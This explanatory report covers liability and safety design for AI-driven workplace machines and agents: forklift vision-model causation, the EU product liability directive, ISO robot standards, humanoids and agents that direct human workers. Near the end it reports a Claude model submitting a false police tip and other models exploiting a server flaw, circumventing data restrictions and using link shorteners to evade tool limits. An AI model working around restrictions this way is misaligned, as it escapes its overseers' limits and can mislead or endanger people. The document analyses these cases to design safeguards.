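In a civil court, the picker must show that the update more likely than not caused the injury. An update that more than doubles the miss rate is enough, because it must then have caused more than half of the misses. If the rate rose only from 2 to 3 in 100, the figures guarantee only that the update caused at least one-third of the misses. The picker could then lose even though the update had made every aisle more dangerous. American courts have used similar reasoning in cases about drugs and chemicals, but they disagree about whether statistics alone can prove what happened to one person.

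If the vision model missed the picker and the brakes were also too worn to stop the forklift, neither fault passes the but-for test, because the other would have caused the injury anyway. In such cases, courts often ask instead whether each fault was a substantial factor in the injury.

When there is more than one fault, who pays may depend on which one caused the injury. Lawyers have long argued over the driver who never pressed the brake pedal in a car whose brakes didn't work. On one view, the bad brakes didn't cause the crash, because the driver never used them. A vendor whose vision model never triggered a stop would be in the driver's position, and whoever neglected the machine's brakes might not be liable.

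### The forklift example, defendant by defendant

The warehouse would pay only through workers' compensation, unless it had signed a contract to reimburse a vendor. If an agency employed the picker, this limit would usually protect both the agency and the warehouse.

The vision vendor looks most exposed to liability if a rerun shows that the old model detects the picker and the new one does not. The picker would ask why nobody tested the update on kneeling people. If the court decided that the model was not a product, the picker would have to prove that the vendor had tested it carelessly. The vendor would blame the manager, but that would probably fail for the reasons above.

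If the vision model did detect the picker and no stop command followed, attention would shift to the routing vendor. Otherwise the vendor has a reasonable defence, because its software followed the customer's settings. The picker would then have to argue that the design was defective, perhaps because one person could switch off a zone without triggering a warning on the vehicles or in the aisle.

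The forklift's manufacturer is generally liable for defective parts in the vehicle it sold, including software. It would argue that this forklift was safe when it left the factory and that another company changed it two weeks before the accident. Worn brakes would probably be a maintenance failure. The picker could sue a contractor that did the maintenance, but exclusivity applies again if the warehouse did its own.

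The integrator is in the same position as Prodomax. It knew the building, and it may have decided that pickers and forklifts would share the aisles. If the vision model misses the picker both before and after the update, the integrator may be the best defendant, because a barrier or a lower speed limit would have worked with either version.

A worker with a strained back would have far fewer parties to seek payment from. If the warehouse bought its quota software, the vendor would argue that the warehouse chose the targets. If the warehouse wrote the software itself, there may be no outside company to sue. Workers' compensation would be the only payment, and the worker might have trouble getting it without a date for the injury.

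### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised product liability rules, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), make manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products without proof of carelessness. Injured workers can claim under the directive, as can consumers and insurers that have taken over a worker's claim. Employers' own liability remains a matter for national law.

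In Europe, software counts as a product whether a company builds it into a machine, sells it separately or runs it as an online service. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) also lists AI systems as products. The question that divided the two sides in Holbrook's case is therefore settled there. The rules don't cover free and open-source software that nobody supplies as part of a business.

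A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. The directive removes this defence if the defect came from software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, as long as the manufacturer controlled it. The vision vendor could not rely on the forklift's good record before the update. The manager's decision would not reduce what the vendor owed either, because compensation can be reduced for the victim's own fault but not for a third party's contribution.

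The picker would still have to prove the defect, the injury and the causal link between them, but would get more help than in an American court. Once the picker had presented a plausible claim, the judge could order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the vendor refused, the judge would presume that the product was defective. The judge would also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

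A broader presumption seems designed for trained models. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the picker shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the judge must presume that defect or link. The vendor can then try to rebut it. In the arithmetic above, a picker who could show only a one-third share might still fail, since one-third is not "likely". The presumption helps more when nobody can explain the miss but the test results look bad.

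A product isn't defective merely because a better version came out later. Manufacturers can also defend a claim by arguing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. A vendor whose vision system fails to detect a kneeling worker would struggle to use it, because the vendor could have found the problem by testing the system on photos of people kneeling.

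The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. A May 2026 correction fixed a slight error in the original date. Member states and Northern Ireland have until 9 December to pass their own laws, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. In June 2026 only about a third of member states had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), so some may well miss the deadline. Because a directive does not directly bind private companies, a worker in a late country would have to rely on judges interpreting existing law broadly enough to match it.

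Forklifts already in use stay under the 1985 rules, which left it uncertain whether software on its own was a product. An update after 8 December might bring an old forklift under the new rules if it changed the vehicle substantially. Courts will have to decide whether replacing the vision model counts as a substantial change.

### Does liability leave gaps?

One side of this argument holds that an employer's costs are too small to give it much reason to slow its forklifts. Ventra paid a $125,000 settlement and a $7,000 fine after Holbrook's death, and the median robot claim in Ohio cost $532. Exclusivity also removes the larger threat of a lawsuit, since the picker can't sue the warehouse or its manager, who are best placed to prevent the injury.

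Lawsuits also come late. A near miss gives nobody a claim, and years can pass before a court rules, as with Holbrook's family. If the parties settle, other warehouses may never learn what went wrong. An inspector can order a change before anyone is hurt and without proving what caused an injury. On this view, preventing injuries has to depend mainly on safety enforcement, particularly for strain injuries and for software that employers write themselves.

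Defenders of liability can answer that fines are small too. Ajin's $1.5 million criminal sentence was exceptional and required a death, while a jury awarded Williams's family $10 million. Lawsuits also reach companies that OSHA has little power over, such as a vendor with no staff on site. They bring out facts, such as the sworn testimony in a private lawsuit about the four-millimetre sensors and the purpose of the walls. Compensation also gives employers some incentive to prevent injuries, because their insurance premiums usually rise with their claims.

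Some critics think liability already goes too far. The Mackinac Center asks how an insurer could price the risk of a harm that the maker did not know about. With trained software, the worry is that vendors will charge more or stay out of the market, leaving people to keep doing dangerous jobs that a machine could do. This is a reasonable fear about rules that hold makers responsible for unknowable failures, but it has less force when a vendor never tested its model on people kneeling.

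The evidence favours the first side about employers and the second about vendors. Because of workers' compensation exclusivity, safety enforcement is the main outside pressure on a manager deciding whether to switch off a zone. Lawsuits are the main pressure on a company that updates the software from another state. Neither enforcement nor lawsuits do much about a quota that the employer's own program sets, unless an inspector can prove that the pace is a hazard, which Washington State failed to do.

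## Which safeguards carry over to AI agents

Fines and lawsuits mostly come after something has gone wrong, so the warehouse also needs safeguards in the aisle to keep the picker from getting hurt. Engineers learned most of these safeguards from accidents with robots that ran fixed programs. A safeguard carries over to an AI system if it works whatever the machine does, but a trained model weakens any safeguard that relies on someone knowing the machine's actions in advance.

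Many of these safeguards appear in ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 covers the finished installation, according to the trade publication The Robot Report. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it. Driverless forklifts have a separate standard, ISO 3691-4, but most of the engineering ideas apply to both industrial robots and driverless forklifts.

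### Fences, locks and restart buttons

A fence prevents collisions without detecting anyone, so it works equally well whether a fixed program or a trained model moves the machine. The fence must enclose everything the machine could reach. If an arm is programmed to repeat the same 27 steps, an engineer can fence off the path it takes. But a trained planner might use any position the joints allow, so the fence has to surround the arm's full reach, or mechanical stops have to shorten that reach.

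Fences are harder to use in a warehouse because forklifts and pickers need the same aisles. The company could still close an aisle with a physical gate while someone clears a jam there.

Energy isolation carries over almost intact. If the worker at risk holds the only key, no update or remote command can undo the lock. Raised forks can still come down without power unless someone lowers or blocks them first. The larger problem is that workers skip this step, because isolating a vehicle's battery takes minutes and clearing a jam may take seconds.

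For short jobs, the next best protection is an authorised restart. The machine stays still until a person outside its reach, who can see that nobody is inside, presses a reset. This would prevent the automatic restarts behind many robot deaths, in which the machine started moving again when a sensor cleared.

This protection can fail in a new way when an AI agent is able to trigger the reset. If a warehouse gives an agent the job of keeping orders moving and lets it clear faults through the software a human dispatcher uses, the agent could restart a stopped forklift from outside the building. It could still do so even if told not to, so it is safer to leave the restart command out of the agent's software and put the reset on a physical button.

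That choice will come up more often as agents get standard ways to operate equipment. Du and Chen mention the Model Hardware Standard, released as a research preview in 2026, which gives any agent a shared specification for running machines such as robotic arms and laboratory liquid handlers. An agent may then command a machine that the agent's developer has never seen, so the machine's own limits have to work.

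### A safety controller that the planner cannot override

A well-designed robot has a separate safety controller that can override the software that plans its movements. The controller monitors a few simple conditions, such as speed, position and whether a gate is open, and cuts the drive power when the robot crosses a limit or the gate opens. Engineers often build it with two channels that check each other, so that a single broken wire stops the robot.

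Functional safety is protection that depends on a control system working correctly. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 clarifies its functional safety requirements and adds cybersecurity where it affects robot safety, according to ANSI, the American standards institute. Cybersecurity matters here because an attacker who can change the safety controller's limits can remove this protection.

A separate controller suits trained software because it doesn't need to evaluate the plan. Even if the planner chooses an absurd route, the controller only has to check that the forklift stays under one metre a second near people. The controller does not prevent harmful decisions that stay within the limits, such as delivering a drum of the wrong chemical.

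ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report, distinguishes using AI inside a safety function from using conventional safety functions to guard equipment that AI controls. The forklift could be built either way. If the vision model is the only thing that makes the forklift stop for a person, the AI is inside the safety function, and the forklift will not stop for anyone the model fails to detect. If a laser scanner stops the forklift for any solid object ahead and the vision model only helps choose the route, the vendor can update the model without changing the stopping function.

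But the scanner also triggers stops for loose plastic wrap and badly parked pallets, and the manager switched off the slow-down zone because of these false stops. The best argument for putting AI inside the safety function is that a model that can tell a person from a pallet would cause fewer false stops, so people would be more likely to leave the safeguard on.

A compromise is to let the vision model add precautions but never remove them. It could slow the forklift when it detects a person far away, but it could not cancel a stop that the scanner triggered. The warehouse would still get some false stops, but a vision error could no longer switch off the scanner's protection.

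Manufacturers who want to use a trained model as the safeguard have little agreed guidance. The 2024 document describes methods and risks but sets no requirements. According to BSI, the British standards body, a more detailed series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to follow it and will also cover how security threats affect an AI system's safety. The series' third part, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026.

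### How much distance a forklift needs

Speed and separation monitoring lets people and machines share a space if the machine slows or stops before they can collide. The required separation is the sum of how far the person can walk while the machine reacts and brakes, how far the machine travels before its brakes act, its braking distance, and a margin for measurement errors.

distance = person's speed × (reaction time + braking time) + machine's speed × reaction time + braking distance + margin

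The figures in the forklift example are assumptions. The person walks towards the forklift at 1.6 metres a second, a value safety engineers commonly use. The forklift takes half a second to detect the person and apply the brakes, then slows by one metre a second every second. The margin is half a metre.

| | Full speed (2 m/s) | Slow-down zone (1 m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Braking time | 2 s | 1 s |
| Person's movement | 1.6 × 2.5 = 4.0 m | 1.6 × 1.5 = 2.4 m |
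| Forklift's movement before braking | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 m | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 m |
| Braking distance | 2² ÷ (2 × 1) = 2.0 m | 1² ÷ (2 × 1) = 0.5 m |
| Margin | 0.5 m | 0.5 m |
| Distance needed | 7.5 m | 3.9 m |

A kneeling picker isn't walking, so the first distance is zero and the forklift needs 3.5 metres at full speed or 1.5 metres in the zone. If the vision model recognises the picker only when the forklift is two metres away, the forklift stops with a metre to spare in the zone. At full speed, it covers one metre before the brakes act and is still moving at about 1.4 metres a second when it reaches the picker. On these figures, the forklift would not have broken the picker's leg, even with the late detection, if the zone had been left on.

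Each extra second of delay before braking also adds 3.6 metres to the distance needed at full speed, because both the person and the forklift keep moving. Uber's one-second delay in Tempe would have had that effect here. If worn brakes halve the braking rate, the distance needed at full speed rises from 7.5 to 12.7 metres.

Engineers can measure a laser scanner's reaction time and expect it to stay about the same. A trained model may recognise a standing adult in the first image but a kneeling one only after ten, so the safety-distance calculation should use the slowest detection time from realistic tests. The formula covers only late detection, and no distance is enough if the model never detects the worker, which is another reason to have a simpler sensor trigger the stop.

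When a robot has to touch people, engineers limit its force. The arm moves slowly, has rounded edges and stops when it meets resistance, and the force limits are tighter where it could trap a body part against something solid. This doesn't suit a two-tonne forklift, which would hit someone hard even at walking pace.

Force limits suit light arms, and they hold whatever the planner decides, as long as the planner can't raise them. But an arm that is harmless carrying a sponge is dangerous carrying a knife. The 2025 standard reflects this by replacing the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", according to IDEC, a maker of automation equipment. An AI agent that chooses its own tools and tasks can therefore go beyond the application that was assessed without anyone changing the hardware.

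### Varying behaviour and remote updates

An engineer can expect a fixed program that passes a test to pass again under the same conditions. Trained software may behave differently the next time, so one successful test on a kneeling dummy proves little, and so does one successful rerun after an accident.

Statistics give a rough idea of how much testing is enough. If a system makes no mistakes in a number of independent trials, its true error rate is, with about 95% confidence, below three divided by that number:

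highest plausible miss rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of trials without a miss

After 300 clean trials, the vision model could still miss up to 1% of kneeling people. If the forklifts meet a kneeling picker 20 times a day, a 1% miss rate means one miss every five days. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean trials. The vendor could run most of them on stored images, but the result would apply to this warehouse only if the images resemble its aisles, its lighting and the way its staff kneel.

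The vendor would need to repeat those trials after every update. Safety law and robot standards already call for a new risk assessment when equipment changes. That rule was easier to follow when a technician had to visit to make the change. An update can now be installed remotely overnight, and a new prompt, a new tool or a reworded task can change an agent's behaviour just as much.

Few employers could redo their whole risk assessment every fortnight. A sensible approach is to assess the risks that depend on the model separately from those that don't. If a scanner and a separate controller stop the forklift, that part of the assessment still holds when the planner changes. Anything that relies on the model needs new tests before the update goes live, so the warehouse should insist on advance notice and the ability to postpone updates and return to the old version. A small customer may not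 have the bargaining power to get those terms.

### Humanoid robots that fall when the power goes

Cutting the power was the right response with almost every machine in the accident record, but it may cause an accident with a robot that balances on two legs, because its motors hold it up. A uniform pole 1.7 metres tall that topples from upright hits the floor with its tip moving at about 7 metres a second (25 kilometres an hour). A humanoid with bending joints would fall differently, but it would still endanger anyone kneeling beside it.

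Keeping people farther away than the robot could fall is safer than having it sit down before its power goes off, because sitting down would make the emergency stop depend on motors and balancing software that may be faulty. This adds roughly the robot's height and outstretched arms to the separation distance. For maintenance, workers can hang the robot from a frame or lay it down and then lock off the power as usual.

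Existing standards leave a gap for mobile robots on industrial sites. According to a proposal for a new standard, published by the British trade association MTA, the driverless truck standard excludes these machines, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, and the service robot standard does not cover industrial sites. Companies were already using such robots, according to the proposal.

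*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* (ISO 25785-1) covers robots that could become unstable without power, including when people misuse them in ways the maker could reasonably foresee. It excludes robots that a human operator steers entirely and workplaces open to the public, so it would not cover a humanoid robot stacking shelves in a shop during opening hours. A second part will cover how integrators install the robots.

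In June 2026 the standard was still a committee draft. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta, a component supplier in the working group, so publication would come around mid-2028. A European adoption project started in January 2026. The EU's new machinery rules apply from January 2027, so manufacturers may have to meet legal requirements for humanoids for more than a year without a dedicated standard.

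No public agency appears to have published a count of injuries involving humanoid robots for 2026. This is weak evidence that the robots are safe, because injury records are poor at identifying robots of any kind.

### AI agents that hire and direct people

Some agents control no machines and only send messages to people. By 2026, companies were using these agents to manage physical work.

Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, put an agent called Luna in charge of a shop in San Francisco. Luna, which ran on Anthropic's Claude models, hired two full-time workers, and Andon Labs formally employs them, according to Fortune (2026). At a café, the company's lead agent advertised for a barista, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers.

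In August 2026, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that the shop had dismissed an employee. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that Luna, the shop's AI manager, had written a lateness policy but did not apply it until someone reminded it. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at Andon Labs reviewed and carried out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026).

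A manager who loses track of a lateness rule might also lose track of a rule that two people must lift a heavy box, though none of these reports describes an injury. Pandey adds that the experiment showed how poorly AI agents act without a direct prompt. That is a serious weakness in a supervisor, since much of the job is noticing dangers nobody has mentioned.

Andon Labs employs the shop's staff, so it owes them the same duties as any other shop owner, and it cannot pass those duties to software.

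It is less clear which safeguards carry over to RentAHuman, a website where AI agents post tasks and pay people to do them. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 profiles and suggests sending someone to inspect a storefront or collect a package. The company's page on the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, mentions an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat, where workers would presumably be near hot dryers and turning drums.

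*A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a lawyer's commentary in JURIST, argues that an AI agent has no legal identity, so the other party to the contract must be the developer, the account holder or the platform. It also argues that the more exactly the software specifies the task, the more the worker looks like an employee. OSHA would have an employer to cite if the worker counts as an employee, but may have none if the worker counts as an independent contractor.

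British law and the Australian model laws also protect people who are not employees, so the most likely duty holder under these laws is the business whose agent posted the task. The platform might also have a duty, since running the marketplace is itself a business. If the account belongs to a private person who does not run a business, safety law may not impose a duty on anyone, and an injured worker would have to sue for negligence.

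JURIST raises the concern that an agent could split a crime into harmless-looking tasks, with no worker knowing the whole plan. Splitting up a repair in the same way could injure someone by accident. An agent might ask one worker to clear a blocked conveyor and another, an hour later, to find out why the conveyor has no power. If the second worker turns the breaker back on while the first still has a hand in the rollers, the conveyor could injure the first worker even though both followed their instructions.

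Most robot safeguards have some equivalent for an agent like this, but it is weaker because a person has to carry it out.

| Safeguard for a machine | Equivalent for an agent that gives instructions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fence | Software prevents the agent from assigning work inside listed danger areas | Someone has to keep the list up to date |
| Energy isolation | The worker locks off the machine and keeps the key, whatever the message says | A worker in a hurry may trust the message |
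| Independent controller | A fixed program checks each task against permits and training records | It blocks only the dangers that somebody listed |
| Separation distance and force limits | Caps on pace, weight and hours that the agent can't raise | For many jobs there is no agreed number |
| Authorised restart | A person on site decides when equipment is safe to use again | That person may not know whom else the agent has sent |
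| Reassessment after a change | A standard set of awkward requests after every new model or prompt | The answers can differ between runs |

Energy isolation is the strongest of these because it does not depend on the agent's decisions. A conveyor worker whose own padlock is on the breaker is safe even if the agent has sent ten other people to the same machine.

### A false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Nobody was hurt, but the case is a useful test of how quickly a company notices that its agent has done something wrong.

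A Claude model was told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a police page with a tip form, it wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, though the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

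A list of prohibited actions usually has gaps, because somebody has to think of each action in advance. A list of permitted actions fails more safely. An agent that directs warehouse staff would be safer if it could assign only the kinds of task that someone had assessed and had to refer everything else to a person.

The police learned of the tip when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable, though by the dates it was 81 days.

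Public accounts don't separate the time Anthropic took to notice from the time it took to report. Either delay would hamper an injury investigation, because the logs an inspector needs might be gone after 81 days. A broken leg gets noticed without monitoring, but a wrong instruction that almost hurt someone may not, and noticing that near miss would let a company act before someone is hurt.

Besides the tip, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on paid or protected data, and used link-shortening services to evade a tool's limits. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. It was assessing its own products, though it also notified the government agencies involved.

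Anthropic described most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that the model worked around an obstacle when it couldn't complete a task. Around machinery, this trait would matter most, because every safety stop is an obstacle to a task. Software agents have evaded download limits, which is a good reason to make sure that a warehouse agent can't reset a stopped forklift, though it doesn't prove that one would.

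Changing the training may make such behaviour rarer, but the company can't be sure it will remove it. The company's other response was to turn off live internet access for its internal evaluations until its monitoring could reliably catch these actions. This is a stronger safeguard because it is a form of physical separation and works even if the training fails.

### Existing duties, new AI rules or technical standards

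People who study workplace AI disagree about what should come next, and some think the existing duties are enough if somebody enforces them. Sadowski and Howard partly support this view, because they would apply established safety methods to AI hazards. In the forklift example, an inspector needs no new law to ask why the slow-down zone was off.

The argument is weaker when the employer has less control over the system. If a vendor changes the model from another state, or an agent hires a stranger for an hour, the duty in the United States may not apply to anyone who could have prevented the harm. Sadowski and Howard also want research that links software features to injuries, which enforcement alone won't produce.

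Supporters of specific AI rules start from that gap. JURIST's commentary argues that lawmakers should settle who the other party is, what duty it owes, and who is responsible for an instruction that should never have been given. It says a generative agent can issue an unlawful instruction that the person who deployed it neither wrote nor could have predicted. That overstates the difficulty a little, because anyone who lets an agent assign repairs can foresee that it will one day send someone to a live machine, even if they can't predict the exact instruction.

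New rules also have practical problems. Lawmakers must define AI, and employers then argue about whether their software qualifies. The New South Wales duty for digital work systems and most of the EU's rules on high-risk systems are not yet in force.

The third camp would rely mainly on technical standards. In Prather's *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a speaker from the standards organisation ASTM argues that existing standards were written for static, isolated machines and overlook risks such as dynamic stability. Unlike a general duty, standards can specify test methods, stopping distances and force limits, so an inspector can check a forklift against a specific limit. In Europe, a manufacturer that follows an officially listed standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement.

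Standards committees are slow, and many of their experts come from companies that will have to comply. The standard for humanoid robots will come out years after the first of those robots. Employers can also treat a standard as the most they have to do and stop looking for dangers it doesn't mention.

For machines, the existing duties and the standards work best together, because the duties apply now and the standards later add specific numbers. ISO 10218 and the humanoid draft are about machines, so neither helps when software that only gives instructions, such as a chatbot, sends a worker to the wrong breaker. A short rule making whoever deploys the agent the duty holder, whether or not the worker is an employee, would probably protect that worker better than another technical standard.
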